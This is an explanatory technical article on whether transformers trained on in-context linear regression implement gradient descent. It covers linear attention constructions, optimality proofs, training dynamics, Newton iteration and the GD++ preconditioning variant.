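# Do Transformers Trained on Regression Tasks Learn Gradient Descent?

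## The regression task and the candidate algorithms

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of items and predicts what comes next. In-context learning is the ability of such a network to solve a new task from examples in its input, with its weights fixed. For example, a language model given the French words *maison* and *chat*, each followed by its English translation, and then *chien*, can answer "dog". Since the weights don't change, whatever turns the examples into a rule happens during one forward pass, a single run from input to output.

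In-context learning is hard to study in language models. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* that it is unclear whether a language model learns a new task from the examples or selects one from the many in its training data. They therefore trained transformers from scratch on artificial problems, mainly linear regression, where statisticians know the best possible answer. Several textbook algorithms reach that answer by different routes and at different speeds, so researchers can compare a trained network's behaviour with each of them.

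### Training on fresh problems

To make one training prompt, Garg and colleagues draw a weight vector $w$ with 20 entries from a standard Gaussian distribution, draw inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ in the same way, and compute each label as $y_i = w^\top x_i$, without noise. The prompt is the sequence $(x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x_{\text{query}})$, where the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are the in-context examples. The network receives the prompt but not $w$, and has to predict the label of $x_{\text{query}}$.

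Training demands a prediction at every input in the sequence, not only at the last one. Writing $f_\theta$ for the network with weights $\theta$, the quantity to minimize is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{k+1}\sum_{i=0}^{k}\bigl(f_\theta(x_1,y_1,\dots,x_i,y_i,x_{i+1})-w^\top x_{i+1}\bigr)^2\right],$$

so the same network must cope with no examples, with 40, and with everything between. Garg and colleagues used a model of the GPT-2 design with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million parameters. Each of the 500,000 training steps took 64 new prompts, which makes 32 million regression problems, and the network never met the same one twice. Training began with inputs in 5 dimensions and 11 pairs per prompt, then added one dimension and two pairs every 2,000 steps. For 50-dimensional problems this gradual start was decisive: without it the loss barely fell in the whole run.

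There are two kinds of learning here. The outer one adjusts $\theta$ over millions of problems using Adam, a variant of gradient descent. The inner one takes place within a single forward pass, where $\theta$ is fixed and the network has to work out one particular $w$ from a few dozen pairs. The question of whether transformers "learn gradient descent" is about the inner process.

Garg and colleagues scaled the squared error so that always predicting zero scores 1. The trained network scored 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40, while least squares scores exactly 0 with 20 or more. Memorization cannot explain the network's accuracy, because if it had stored all 32 million weight vectors from training and used the best one, its error would still have been about 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 distinct weight vectors did about as well as the original, although the best of those 10,000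 would leave an error of about 0.5. The network must therefore be computing a good approximation of $w$ from the examples. The errors alone do not identify the procedure it uses, because any accurate method gives nearly the least-squares answer on these problems.

Later experiments keep this scheme but change the details. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) mostly uses 10 examples in 10 dimensions, with inputs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and scores only the final prediction. *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) mainly uses 8 dimensions and sometimes adds noise to the labels. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) stays close to the original format but sometimes stretches the input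 distribution, which makes the problems much harder for gradient descent.

### Tokens, layers and attention

The network receives a prompt as a list of vectors called tokens. Garg and colleagues make each $x_i$ and each $y_i$ a separate token, padding $y_i$ with zeros to the length of $x_i$. Their model then uses a learned linear map to turn every token into a vector of 256 numbers. Von Oswald and colleagues put each pair into a single token $(x_i, y_i)$ and give the query a zero in place of its label.

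A layer takes the current vector at each position, the hidden state $h_t$, and adds a correction to it. Attention is the part of the layer that moves information between positions. From each hidden state it computes three vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. (The query vector $q_t$ exists at every position and is not the query input $x_{\text{query}}$. The clash of names is unfortunate but standard.) In softmax attention, the usual kind, one head performs the update

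$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + W_O\sum_{j}\frac{\exp(q_t^\top k_j)}{\sum_r \exp(q_t^\top k_r)}\,v_j ,$$

where $W_O$ is another learned matrix. Several heads do this side by side and the layer adds up their results. Most implementations also divide $q_t^\top k_j$ by the square root of the key length, to keep the exponentials in a sensible range. Linear attention drops the exponentials and the division:

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + W_O\sum_{j}(q_t^\top k_j)\,v_j .$$

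The difference matters for regression. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so the head forms a weighted average of the values. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) compares this to kernel smoothing, which predicts by averaging the labels of nearby points. Linear attention can give a position any weight, including a negative one, and its output is a polynomial in the input, which is a sum of products. Regression algorithms consist largely of such sums, and with suitable parameters a single linear attention layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent.

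GPT-2 models also apply a causal mask, which restricts both sums to positions $j \le t$. The prediction for $x_{i+1}$ can then use only the first $i$ pairs, which lets training score every position at once without leaking answers. The layers of von Oswald and colleagues have no such mask, so every token can use all the examples.

A standard layer also contains a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately, and layer normalization, which rescales a vector to a fixed mean and variance. After the last layer, a linear readout converts the hidden state at the query into a number, the prediction.

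### The candidate algorithms

Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ example inputs and $y$ the vector of their labels. Let $S = X^\top X/n$ be the second-moment matrix of the inputs and $b = X^\top y/n$. Half the mean squared error on the examples, $L(w)=\frac{1}{2n}\|Xw-y\|^2$, has gradient $Sw-b$. Some authors omit the factor $1/n$, which changes only the scale of the step size or the penalty.

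**Gradient descent** starts from $w_0=0$ and repeats

$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta\,(S w_k - b)$$

with a step size $\eta$. The first step gives $w_1=\eta b$, so the prediction for the query is $\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i^\top x_{\text{query}})$. As Zhao observes, this is a sum of the labels weighted by how similar each input is to the query, which already looks much like attention.

**Preconditioned gradient descent** multiplies the gradient by a matrix $P$ that evens out the curvature:

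$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \eta P\,(S w_k - b).$$

The ideal choice is $P=S^{-1}$, which solves the problem in one step with $\eta=1$. But $S$ changes with every prompt, so a $P$ fixed in the network's weights can suit only the inputs typical of training. Zhao warns that such a $P$ may be a hindrance on inputs with a different covariance. A related algorithm, GD++, instead transforms the inputs at each step.

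**Ordinary least squares** is the destination of both methods rather than a route:

$$w = S^{+}b .$$

Here $S^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $S$, which equals the inverse when one exists. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and the formula selects the shortest. For a single input and an intercept, Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, writes the prediction at a point $u$ as $\bar y + \frac{C}{V}(u-\bar x)$, where $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ are the means, $C$ is the covariance of $x$ and $y$, and $V$ is the variance of $x$. Dividing by $V$ is difficult for linear attention, which only multiplies and adds. Hagiwara notes that gradient descent carries out the division implicitly through many multiplications and additions. Layer normalization offers another way, since it divides by a standard deviation.

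**Ridge regression** adds a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the weights:

$$w = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1}X^\top y .$$

Suppose the true weights are Gaussian with variance $\tau^2$ and the label noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$. Then, as Akyürek and colleagues explain, ridge regression with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other predictor has a lower average squared error. As the noise goes to zero, ridge regression becomes ordinary least squares. Training minimizes average squared error, so a large enough and well-trained network should end up close to ridge whatever algorithm it uses. A close match is therefore good evidence that training worked, but rather poor evidence about which algorithm the network learned.

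**The iterative Newton method**, also called Newton–Schulz iteration, builds up an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$ and uses it in place of the inverse:

$$M_{k+1} = 2M_k - M_k S M_k, \qquad w_k = M_k b .$$

Its attraction, as *Fast and Stable Triangular Inversion for Delta-Rule Linear Transformers* (2026) notes after the numerical analyst Nicholas Higham, is that it needs only matrix multiplication. A common starting point is $M_0=\alpha S$ with $\alpha$ strictly below $2/\lambda_{\max}^2$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $S$. (Fu and colleagues print the limiting value itself, at which the estimate never converges in the direction of that eigenvalue.)

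### The condition number and the number of steps

In practice, these methods differ mainly in how well they work on uneven data. The condition number $\kappa=\lambda_{\max}/\lambda_{\min}$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $S$, excluding the zero eigenvalues that appear when there are too few examples. A large $\kappa$ means the error surface is a long, narrow valley, steep across and nearly flat along the bottom.

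In a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, each gradient step multiplies the remaining error by $1-\eta\lambda$. The steepest direction limits the step size, since the method diverges once $\eta$ exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$. With $\eta=1/\lambda_{\max}$, each step multiplies the error in the flattest direction by $1-1/\kappa$, so reducing it to a fraction $\varepsilon$ takes about $\kappa\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ steps. This is slow even for well-behaved random inputs, since 40 Gaussian inputs in 20 dimensions typically give a $\kappa$ of a few tens. At $\kappa=30$, a 12-layer network that took one such step per layer would still have two thirds of the error in the flattest direction.

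Preconditioning replaces the condition number of $S$ with that of $PS$, which is 1 for the ideal $P$. Ordinary least squares and ridge regression are formulas, so they have no step count, but iterative methods for solving them do. The ridge penalty helps those methods because it raises every eigenvalue by the same amount, which lowers the ratio of the largest to the smallest. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) defines the condition number from the singular values of the data matrix, which gives the square root of the $\kappa$ used here, so a value of 5 in that paper corresponds to $\kappa = 25$.

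Newton iteration is far less sensitive. Let $R_k=I-M_kS$ be the error of the inverse after $k$ iterations. Substituting the update gives

$$R_{k+1} = I-(2M_k-M_kSM_k)S = (I-M_kS)^2 = R_k^2 ,$$

so each iteration squares whatever error is left. After $k$ iterations the error is the starting error to the power $2^k$, the formula that *Systematic Review of Newton-Schulz Iterations with Unified Factorizations* (2022) gives, and the method converges whenever the eigenvalues of $R_0$ are below one in size. Starting from $M_0=S/\lambda_{\max}^2$, the flattest direction has an error of $1-1/\kappa^2$, and reaching $\varepsilon$ takes about $2\log_2\kappa+\log_2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ iterations. Making $\kappa$ a hundred times larger costs gradient descent a hundred times as many steps. It costs Newton iteration about 13 more.

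Gradient descent can need many more steps than Newton iteration to reach the same error. If one gradient step leaves 0.9 of the error in some direction, $k$ steps leave $0.9^k$, which first drops below 0.001 at step 66. Newton iteration squares the error at each step, so it gets from 0.9 to below 0.001 in seven iterations.

| Newton iterations | Gradient steps that leave the same error | Error left |
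|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.656 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.430 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.034 |
| 6 | 64 | 0.0012 |
| 7 | 128 | 0.0000014 |

The numbers in the middle column are related because gradient descent from zero adds the terms of a power series for the inverse one at a time, while Newton iteration doubles the number of terms at each step. *Convergence Rate Improvement of Richardson and Newton-Schulz Iterations* (2020) works out this connection in general form. If Newton iteration starts from $M_0=\eta I$, its $k$-th weight vector is exactly the one gradient descent reaches after $2^k$ steps. A single snapshot of a network's answer therefore cannot distinguish the two methods. They differ in how fast they progress, so Fu and colleagues compare the network with both methods layer by layer.

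Newton iteration converges faster than gradient descent, but it has to multiply whole matrices and keep one in memory, while gradient descent keeps only a vector.

### Expressing, learning and resembling an algorithm

The claim that transformers "implement" gradient descent can mean three different things, and the literature slides between them.

The claim that a transformer learns an algorithm can mean that some setting of its weights makes it run the algorithm. Such settings exist for nearly all the candidate algorithms. Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can take one gradient step with a fixed number of layers and a hidden state whose size grows in proportion to the dimension $d$. With a hidden state that grows as $d^2$, it can update a ridge solution to include one more example. Fu and colleagues prove that $k$ iterations of Newton's method fit into $k$ layers plus a constant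 number of extra ones. These proofs don't rule out any candidate, since the same architecture can also run its rivals. Akyürek and colleagues note that their bounds concern what is enough to "implement (though not necessarily learn)" each algorithm.

It can mean, more strongly, that training finds such a setting. Liu and colleagues found a wide gap between possible and trained performance in networks built only from polynomial operations, a family that includes linear attention. One such network, with its weights set to perform gradient descent, reached a mean squared error of about $10^{-13}$, while standard training of networks in this family got stuck near $10^{-5}$. Von Oswald and colleagues said it was not clear that training would ever arrive at the weights constructed by Akyürek and colleagues, and offered a simpler construction that they could look for in trained networks.

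In November 2026, Hagiwara wrote that it was still unclear whether training produces the known implementations. Hagiwara's own positive result is narrow. A two-layer network with masked linear attention and layer normalization, trained on one-input regression, learned to use the closed-form solution that Hagiwara had constructed by hand. But the training targets were the least-squares predictions themselves, and a penalty pushed the weights towards zero. Such a match is also hard to check, because many different weight settings compute the same function. In linear attention, doubling one matrix and halving another can leave every output unchanged, so a network may run an algorithm with weights that look nothing like the textbook version.

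In the weakest sense, a network has learned an algorithm if it gives similar answers. Researchers can test this on any network without examining its internals, either by comparing its predictions with the algorithm's or by fitting a linear model to its predictions and comparing the implicit weight vectors. But a long run of gradient descent, a few Newton iterations and the least-squares formula all give the same answers on an easy problem. Comparing answers therefore helps identify which algorithm the network learned only where the candidates differ: partway through the computation, on badly conditioned inputs, or on data unlike the training data.

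Current summaries mix these meanings. The overview in *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) lists preconditioned gradient descent for trained linear transformers, evidence that transformers can realize Newton-type methods, and ridge regression for a trained softmax transformer. These findings concern different architectures and rest on different kinds of proof, so they need not conflict. Determining whether transformers trained on regression learn gradient descent requires knowing which algorithm training produces and how much a resemblance to gradient descent can prove. The following sections address these two questions, using hand-set weights only for comparison with trained networks.

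## One layer of linear attention

The case that transformers learn gradient descent is strongest for the smallest model, a single layer of linear attention with one head, no feed-forward network and no layer normalization. Researchers can write down weights that make this layer perform a gradient descent step, compare them with the trained weights entry by entry, and prove which weights training converges to.

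### Weights that perform one gradient step

With each example in a single token and a zero in place of the query's label, von Oswald and colleagues set

$$W_K=W_Q=\begin{pmatrix} I&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\ w_0^\top&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=\frac{\eta}{n}I,$$

where $w_0$ is the starting weight vector and $\eta$ the step size. The key and query matrices delete the label, so the attention score between two tokens is the dot product of their inputs. The value matrix deletes the input and leaves $w_0^\top x_i-y_i$, the error that the starting weights make on example $i$. The head adds up these errors, each multiplied by $x_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$, and after scaling by $\eta/n$ the sum is exactly $\eta$ times the gradient, applied to the query.

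Take the examples (1, 2), (2, 4) and (−1, −2), where every label is twice its input. Let the query be 3, the step size 0.4 and the starting weight 0.

| Example | Score (input × 3) | Value (minus the label) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | −2 | −6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | −4 | −24 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 2 | −6 |

The products add up to −36, and multiplying by 0.4/3 gives −4.8. The query's label entry holds the negative of the prediction, so the readout multiplies it by −1 and returns 4.8. The first step of gradient descent gives the same prediction, since $b=(2+8+2)/3=4$, the weight moves from 0 to $0.4\times4=1.6$, and $1.6\times3=4.8$. The true answer is 6.

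A step size of 0.5 would have given exactly 6, because in one dimension the perfect step is $1/S$, and here $S=2$. But the layer has to use one compromise value of $\eta$ for all prompts.

The layer also changes the examples' labels from 2, 4 and −2 to 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, which is what remains after subtracting the predictions made with the new weight of 1.6. A second layer of the same kind could therefore take a second step.

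The output depends only on the products $W_OW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$. Multiplying one by a nonzero constant and dividing the other by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, so any comparison with trained weights has to allow for this rescaling.

### What training finds

Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a layer with Adam from small random weights, drawing 2,048 new problems for every training step. Each problem had 10 noiseless examples in 10 dimensions, with uniform inputs. They also took one step of gradient descent from zero, with the step size that gave the lowest average loss on 10,000 problems, and compared it with the trained layer on 10,000 validation problems.

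The trained layer and the single step of gradient descent had the same loss and made almost the same predictions. Neither predicted well, because with this many examples and dimensions, even the best single step leaves about half the squared error of always predicting zero. Their agreement is more informative because they made nearly the same large errors.

The next comparison used sensitivities, the derivatives of the prediction with respect to the query input. Because the prediction is linear in the query, the sensitivity is the layer's implicit weight vector. This vector has 10 dimensions, so it allows a fuller comparison than the prediction, which is only one number per prompt. The vectors from the trained layer and from gradient descent had nearly the same direction and length.

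Von Oswald and colleagues also compared the weights directly. They computed the average diagonal entry of the trained $W_K^\top W_Q$, divided that matrix by it, and multiplied $W_OW_V$ by the same number. After this rescaling, the trained matrices closely matched the constructed ones on visual inspection. They also averaged the trained and constructed matrices, and the resulting layer had the same loss as both. Averaging two networks that solve a problem in different ways usually produces one that performs poorly, so this result supports the visual comparison, though it adds little evidence once the matrices agree.

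The remaining tests changed the data. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the trained layer and the gradient step deteriorated quickly and together. Rescaling the targets also affected both equally, but this test is weak because both predictions are proportional to the targets. Once the weights match, the predictions must agree in all these tests. Such tests matter more for deep networks, where comparing weights directly often fails.

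The last test applied the layer repeatedly, although training had used it only once. Both the layer and gradient descent soon diverged. The step size that works best for a single step is about half the inverse of the average eigenvalue of $S$, so repeating the step magnifies the error in any direction whose eigenvalue is more than about four times the average. A few prompts with such a direction are enough to make the average loss diverge. Multiplying each update by a damping factor of 0.75 raises the limit to just over five times the average, and both losses then fell steadily and together for 50 steps. At other damping strengths, gradient descent was slightly more robust than the layer.

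With some random seeds, the loss barely moved for a very long time and then suddenly dropped to the level reached by gradient descent. Adding a second attention head removed these stalls. Training on a fixed set of a few thousand problems led to nearly the same solution as training on new ones at every step.

### Why the best layer takes a gradient step

Three groups proved in 2023 that this outcome is no accident. The core of the argument is short. In the most general layer of this kind, the prediction is

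$$\hat y=\bigl(p^\top S\,U+p^\top b\,r^\top+v\,b^\top U+v\,s\,r^\top\bigr)x_{\text{query}},$$

where $s$ is the average squared label, $p$ and $v$ come from the last row of $W_OW_V$, and $U$ and $r$ come from $W_K^\top W_Q$. Now flip the sign of every label. The right answer flips too, but the first and last terms stay as they are. Since $w$ and $-w$ are equally likely, these two terms can only add error, and the best layer sets them to zero. The two middle terms combine into

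$$\hat y=(Pb)^\top x_{\text{query}},\qquad P^\top = vU+p\,r^\top .$$

This is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. Training only has to choose $P$.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, prove which $P$ is best when inputs and weight vectors come from standard Gaussian distributions and the labels have Gaussian noise. They first show that minimizing the loss means bringing the layer's implicit weight vector as close as possible to the ridge solution. The layer cannot reach that solution, because ridge regression inverts a matrix that depends on the prompt, while the layer computes only a low-degree polynomial in the inputs. They then show that the best $P$ is a multiple of the identity, which gives plain gradient descent, because rotating the inputs leaves their distribution unchanged. Every global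 minimum of the loss computes this same function. The argument also works for the uniform inputs of von Oswald and colleagues, which lack full rotational symmetry, because swapping coordinates or flipping their signs leaves the distribution unchanged.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, treat noiseless Gaussian inputs with an arbitrary covariance $\Sigma$, keeping the weight vectors standard Gaussian. The best preconditioner is then

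$$P=\Gamma^{-1},\qquad \Gamma=\Bigl(1+\frac1n\Bigr)\Sigma+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{n}I .$$

$P$ approaches $\Sigma^{-1}$ as the number of examples grows. When there are few examples, the second term of $\Gamma$ acts as a regularizer, much like a ridge penalty. Suppose the inputs have two directions with variances 1 and 0.01. With 1,000 examples, the layer recovers on average more than 99% of the true weight in the first direction and 91% in the second. With 10 examples, it recovers 83% in the first and only 9% in the second.

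This dependence on the input distribution is the main change when inputs are not isotropic (they vary more in some directions than in others). Plain gradient descent then works poorly, because one step from zero gives a weight vector close to a multiple of $\Sigma w$ rather than to $w$. Mahankali and colleagues obtain exactly $\Sigma^{-1}$, up to a step size, but they assume that the weight vectors have covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$, which makes directions with little input variation as important as those with a lot.

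Because the loss is not convex, training might not reach a global minimum. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that it does under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The proof uses the loss averaged over all possible problems and merges $W_K^\top W_Q$ into a single trainable matrix. It assumes that $W_OW_V$ starts with $\sigma$ in the entry that carries the label and zeros elsewhere, and that the merged matrix starts as $\sigma$ times a positive semidefinite matrix of unit norm, with zeros in the label's row and column. It also requires $\sigma^2\|\Gamma\|\sqrt d<2$, so for 10 standard Gaussian inputs in 10 dimensions, $\sigma$ must be below about 0.55. Under these conditions, training converges to the preconditioner $\Gamma^{-1}$ that Ahn and colleagues found.

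None of these proofs exactly covers the original experiment, in which von Oswald and colleagues used Adam, separate key and query matrices, and random starting values in every entry. But the proofs and the experiment support each other, because training in the experiment reached the layer the proofs identify as best, without the special start.

### Inputs with a different covariance

The trained layer stores $\Gamma^{-1}$ in its weights and applies it to every new prompt. This matrix depends on the training inputs, including the number of examples in each training prompt. A layer trained on prompts of 10 standard Gaussian examples in 10 dimensions has $\Gamma=2.1\,I$. Given a prompt with a million examples, it predicts only about 10/21 of the true answer, while least squares would be exact. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that the excess error shrinks roughly as $1/M+1/N^2$, where $M$ is the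 number of examples in the new prompt and $N$ the number in each training prompt, so adding examples to the new prompt cannot remove the second term.

Changing the scale of the inputs causes larger errors. If every example input in the prompt is $c$ times as large as in training, then $S$ grows by $c^2$, the stored $\Gamma^{-1}$ no longer cancels it, and the layer's prediction is about $c^2$ times the true answer. Doubling the inputs, for example, makes the prediction about four times the true answer. Rescaling would not affect least squares. The layer still predicts well with noisy labels and, given a long enough prompt, with a query drawn from a different distribution than the examples.

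Training on varied covariances does not fix this, because the layer still has to use one matrix for every prompt. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett drew a new diagonal covariance for each prompt, with each entry from an exponential distribution with mean 1. Training still converges to a global minimum, but in the limit of long prompts, that minimum multiplies $b$ by 1/3 in each direction. This is right only in directions where the variance is 3, and on average the prediction is a third of the true answer. The weakness is in the architecture, so more varied training data cannot remove it.

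### The path that training takes

Theorists usually merge the key and query matrices, although real transformers keep them separate. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett merged them, as does *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026). In *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025) show that merging them changes the course of training but not where it ends.

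With merged matrices, the gradient vanishes only at the all-zero weights, which are an unstable fixed point, and at the global minima. If the weights start small, they stay near zero for a while, so the loss plateaus and then falls in one abrupt drop. The plateau's length is proportional to $\ln(1/w_{\text{init}})$, where $w_{\text{init}}$ is the size of the starting weights.

With separate key and query matrices, training can get stuck at many more points. Zhang, Singh and colleagues first study layers with several heads in which each head's key and query matrices have rank one, so a head can handle only one direction of the input at a time. For $D$-dimensional inputs, the layer then has $2^D$ fixed points, one for each subset of the eigenvectors of the input covariance. When the weights start small, training visits only $D+1$ of them. It begins with the empty set and adds one eigenvector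 at a time, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. At each drop in the loss, one head's weights grow and its key and query vectors line up with the next eigenvector. The time this takes scales as $1/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, so a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 takes about 16 times as long as one with 0.4.

They simulated this with four heads, 31 examples and eigenvalues of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The simulated runs closely followed their formula, which gives plateaus at losses of 1, 0.64, 0.38 and 0.21 and a final loss of 0.14.

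A layer that stops on one of these plateaus performs principal component regression, which fits only the directions in which the inputs vary most. It still takes one preconditioned gradient step, but $P$ is zero in the directions it has not yet learned. Training fills in $P$ one direction at a time, without changing the kind of algorithm the layer implements.

The intermediate plateaus depend on the rank of each head's key and query matrices. When the rank is higher, the head learns several directions in quick succession, and long plateaus occur only when a new head has to start from near zero. A single head with full-size matrices, like the one von Oswald and colleagues trained, should therefore have one long plateau at the beginning, which is what their stalled seeds look like. Near zero, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of two other small weights, so halving the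 starting weights roughly doubles the length of the plateau. This could explain why seeds differ so much and why a second head helps, since it provides another chance to leave the plateau early. The equations describe plain gradient descent rather than Adam, so they account for the shape of these curves better than for their timing.

Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus, and at the largest scale Zhang, Singh and colleagues tried, the loss decayed smoothly from the start. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) applies the same equations to an idealized form of Muon, an optimizer that evens out its updates across directions, and finds that all heads learn at the same time. Learning one component after another therefore results from training by gradient descent from small weights and is not inherent to linear attention.

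Merged and separate matrices also need enough training problems to reach the same solution. In *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024), both arrived at a similar diagonal solution when data were plentiful, but separate matrices gave a lower error on new problems when there were fewer training problems than the square of the input dimension.

### How little else one layer can do

The one-layer result is solid, but it doesn't show that training selects gradient descent over other algorithms. For any weights, even untrained ones, the useful part of the layer's prediction has the form $(Pb)^\top x_{\text{query}}$, which is a preconditioned gradient step, and training finds a good $P$.

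The clearest sign of this is a theorem of Mahankali and colleagues about labels that are not linear in the inputs. Suppose each prompt's labels come from a different neural network, of any depth, with random Gaussian weights. With standard Gaussian inputs, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on the *linear* regression loss, and only the step size changes. A linear model may fit such data very poorly, but the layer cannot use any other structure. Because the layer takes a linear regression step even here, its doing so on linear data is little evidence of how well that algorithm suits the task.

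What to call the algorithm is partly a matter of taste. Ahn and colleagues call the trained function a step of preconditioned gradient descent, while Zhang, Singh and colleagues describe the same formula as approximate least squares, which is accurate for long prompts with inputs like those seen in training. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) derives a similar formula for a softmax head on very long inputs, where the head estimates the covariance between inputs and labels and applies it to the query. This is also one gradient step from zero. Tests with rescaled inputs rule out least squares, because the layer fails on them and least squares would not. But no experiment on a single layer can distinguish the first step of gradient descent from the start of a Newton iteration, because the two are the same when $M_0=\eta I$.

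A deeper network has alternatives to plain gradient descent. The rows of $W_OW_V$ that would change the inputs have no effect on a single layer's prediction, but they can affect a deeper network's, because later layers use the changed inputs. Deep networks can also reach much lower error than one gradient step. For standard Gaussian inputs without noise, the best single layer's error is $(d+1)/(n+d+1)$ times that of always predicting zero. With 20 dimensions and 40 examples that ratio is 0.34, whereas the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.0006. Its extra layers could be taking more gradient steps or running a faster method, and the one-layer theorems don't indicate which.

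## Several layers of linear attention

A stack of $K$ gradient-descent layers takes $K$ steps, because each layer outputs the residual labels that the next layer uses. Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained stacks generally reach a lower loss than $K$ steps of gradient descent. The improvement comes from the rows of $W_OW_V$ that change the inputs.

### How one layer makes the next step easier

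GD++ is gradient descent with one addition. The key and query matrices stay as they were in the one-step construction, and the other two become

$$W_V=\begin{pmatrix} I&0\\ w_0^\top&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_O=\begin{pmatrix}-\gamma I&0\\0&\eta/n\end{pmatrix}.$$

The label entry takes a gradient step as before. At the same time, every input, including the query, changes to

$$x\leftarrow (I-\gamma X^\top X)\,x .$$

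(Von Oswald and colleagues store the inputs as columns and so write $XX^\top$.) The matrix $X^\top X$ is $n$ times the second-moment matrix $S$. After the change it becomes $(I-\gamma X^\top X)\,X^\top X\,(I-\gamma X^\top X)$, which has the same eigenvectors, and each eigenvalue $v$ turns into

$$v(1-\gamma v)^2 .$$

As long as $\gamma v$ is below 1, this shrinks large eigenvalues a lot and barely changes small ones, so the long, narrow valley becomes rounder.

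Von Oswald and colleagues report that, over 10,000 problems with 25 examples per prompt, the smallest eigenvalue was 0.097 and the largest 7.712, a condition number of about 80. The trained network had $\gamma=0.099$. On this range, the function $v(1-\gamma v)^2$ peaks at 1.50, where $v=1/(3\gamma)\approx3.37$, and is lowest at the smallest eigenvalue, where it equals 0.095. The condition number therefore falls to $1.50/0.095\approx16$. The table shows four eigenvalues after this layer and after a second one, with either the same $\gamma$ or a larger one.

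| Original eigenvalue | After one layer ($\gamma=0.099$) | After a second, same $\gamma$ | After a second, $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.097 | 0.095 | 0.093 | 0.086 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 3.37 | 1.50 | 1.09 | 0.09 |
| 7.712 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| **Condition number over the whole range** | 16 (from 80) | 12 | 3.4 |

These condition numbers use the largest and smallest eigenvalues across 10,000 problems, so a typical prompt starts out better conditioned. (The published eigenvalues also fit inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 better than the stated −1 to 1, for which even the average eigenvalue would be $25/3$. Rescaling the inputs changes the right $\gamma$ but not the argument.) A larger $\gamma$ is risky because a direction with $\gamma v$ close to 1 almost disappears from the data. Von Oswald and colleagues saw condition numbers rise sharply once $\gamma$ went above about 0.1,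 and the trained $\gamma$ was just below that range.

In the noiseless case, each layer multiplies the remaining error in a direction by $1-\eta v$, where $v$ is the current eigenvalue for that direction and $\eta$ now absorbs the factor $1/n$. The largest eigenvalue has fallen from 7.7 to 1.5, so the second layer can take a step five times as large without diverging, and the error in the flattest direction shrinks about five times as fast.

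After $K$ plain gradient steps, the remaining error is a polynomial of degree $K$ in the original eigenvalue $v$. GD++ triples the degree of the transformed eigenvalue at every layer, so after $K$ layers the error has degree $1+3+\dots+3^{K-1}=(3^K-1)/2$. Two layers give degree 4 and five layers give degree 121. The network cannot choose all the polynomial's coefficients freely, since it has only one $\eta$ and one $\gamma$ per layer, but five GD++ layers still give it far more flexibility than five plain steps.

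GD++ is also a form of preconditioned gradient descent. In the second layer, changing the inputs has the same effect as multiplying the gradient by $(I-\gamma X^\top X)^2$. A single layer has to store one preconditioner for all prompts, whereas GD++ computes its preconditioner from each prompt's data, with only $\gamma$ fixed in the weights.

### Shared and separate weights

The simplest deep model applies one layer twice with the same weights. Von Oswald and colleagues trained such a model and compared it with two steps each of gradient descent and GD++. They tuned $\eta$ and $\gamma$ to minimize the loss, not to imitate the network. The trained model beat gradient descent and matched GD++. Early in training its implicit weight vectors were close to those of gradient descent, but by the end they were much closer to those of GD++.

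The trained weights also agree with the construction. In a model that applies one layer three times, $W_K^\top W_Q$ was close to a multiple of the identity on the inputs. $W_OW_V$ had nearly equal diagonal entries for the inputs, corresponding to the construction's $-\gamma I$, and a separate entry for the label, which sets the step size. After the same rescaling as for a single layer, von Oswald and colleagues could average the trained weights of the two-layer model with those of GD++ without raising the loss. They got the same result with a model that applied its layer ten times.

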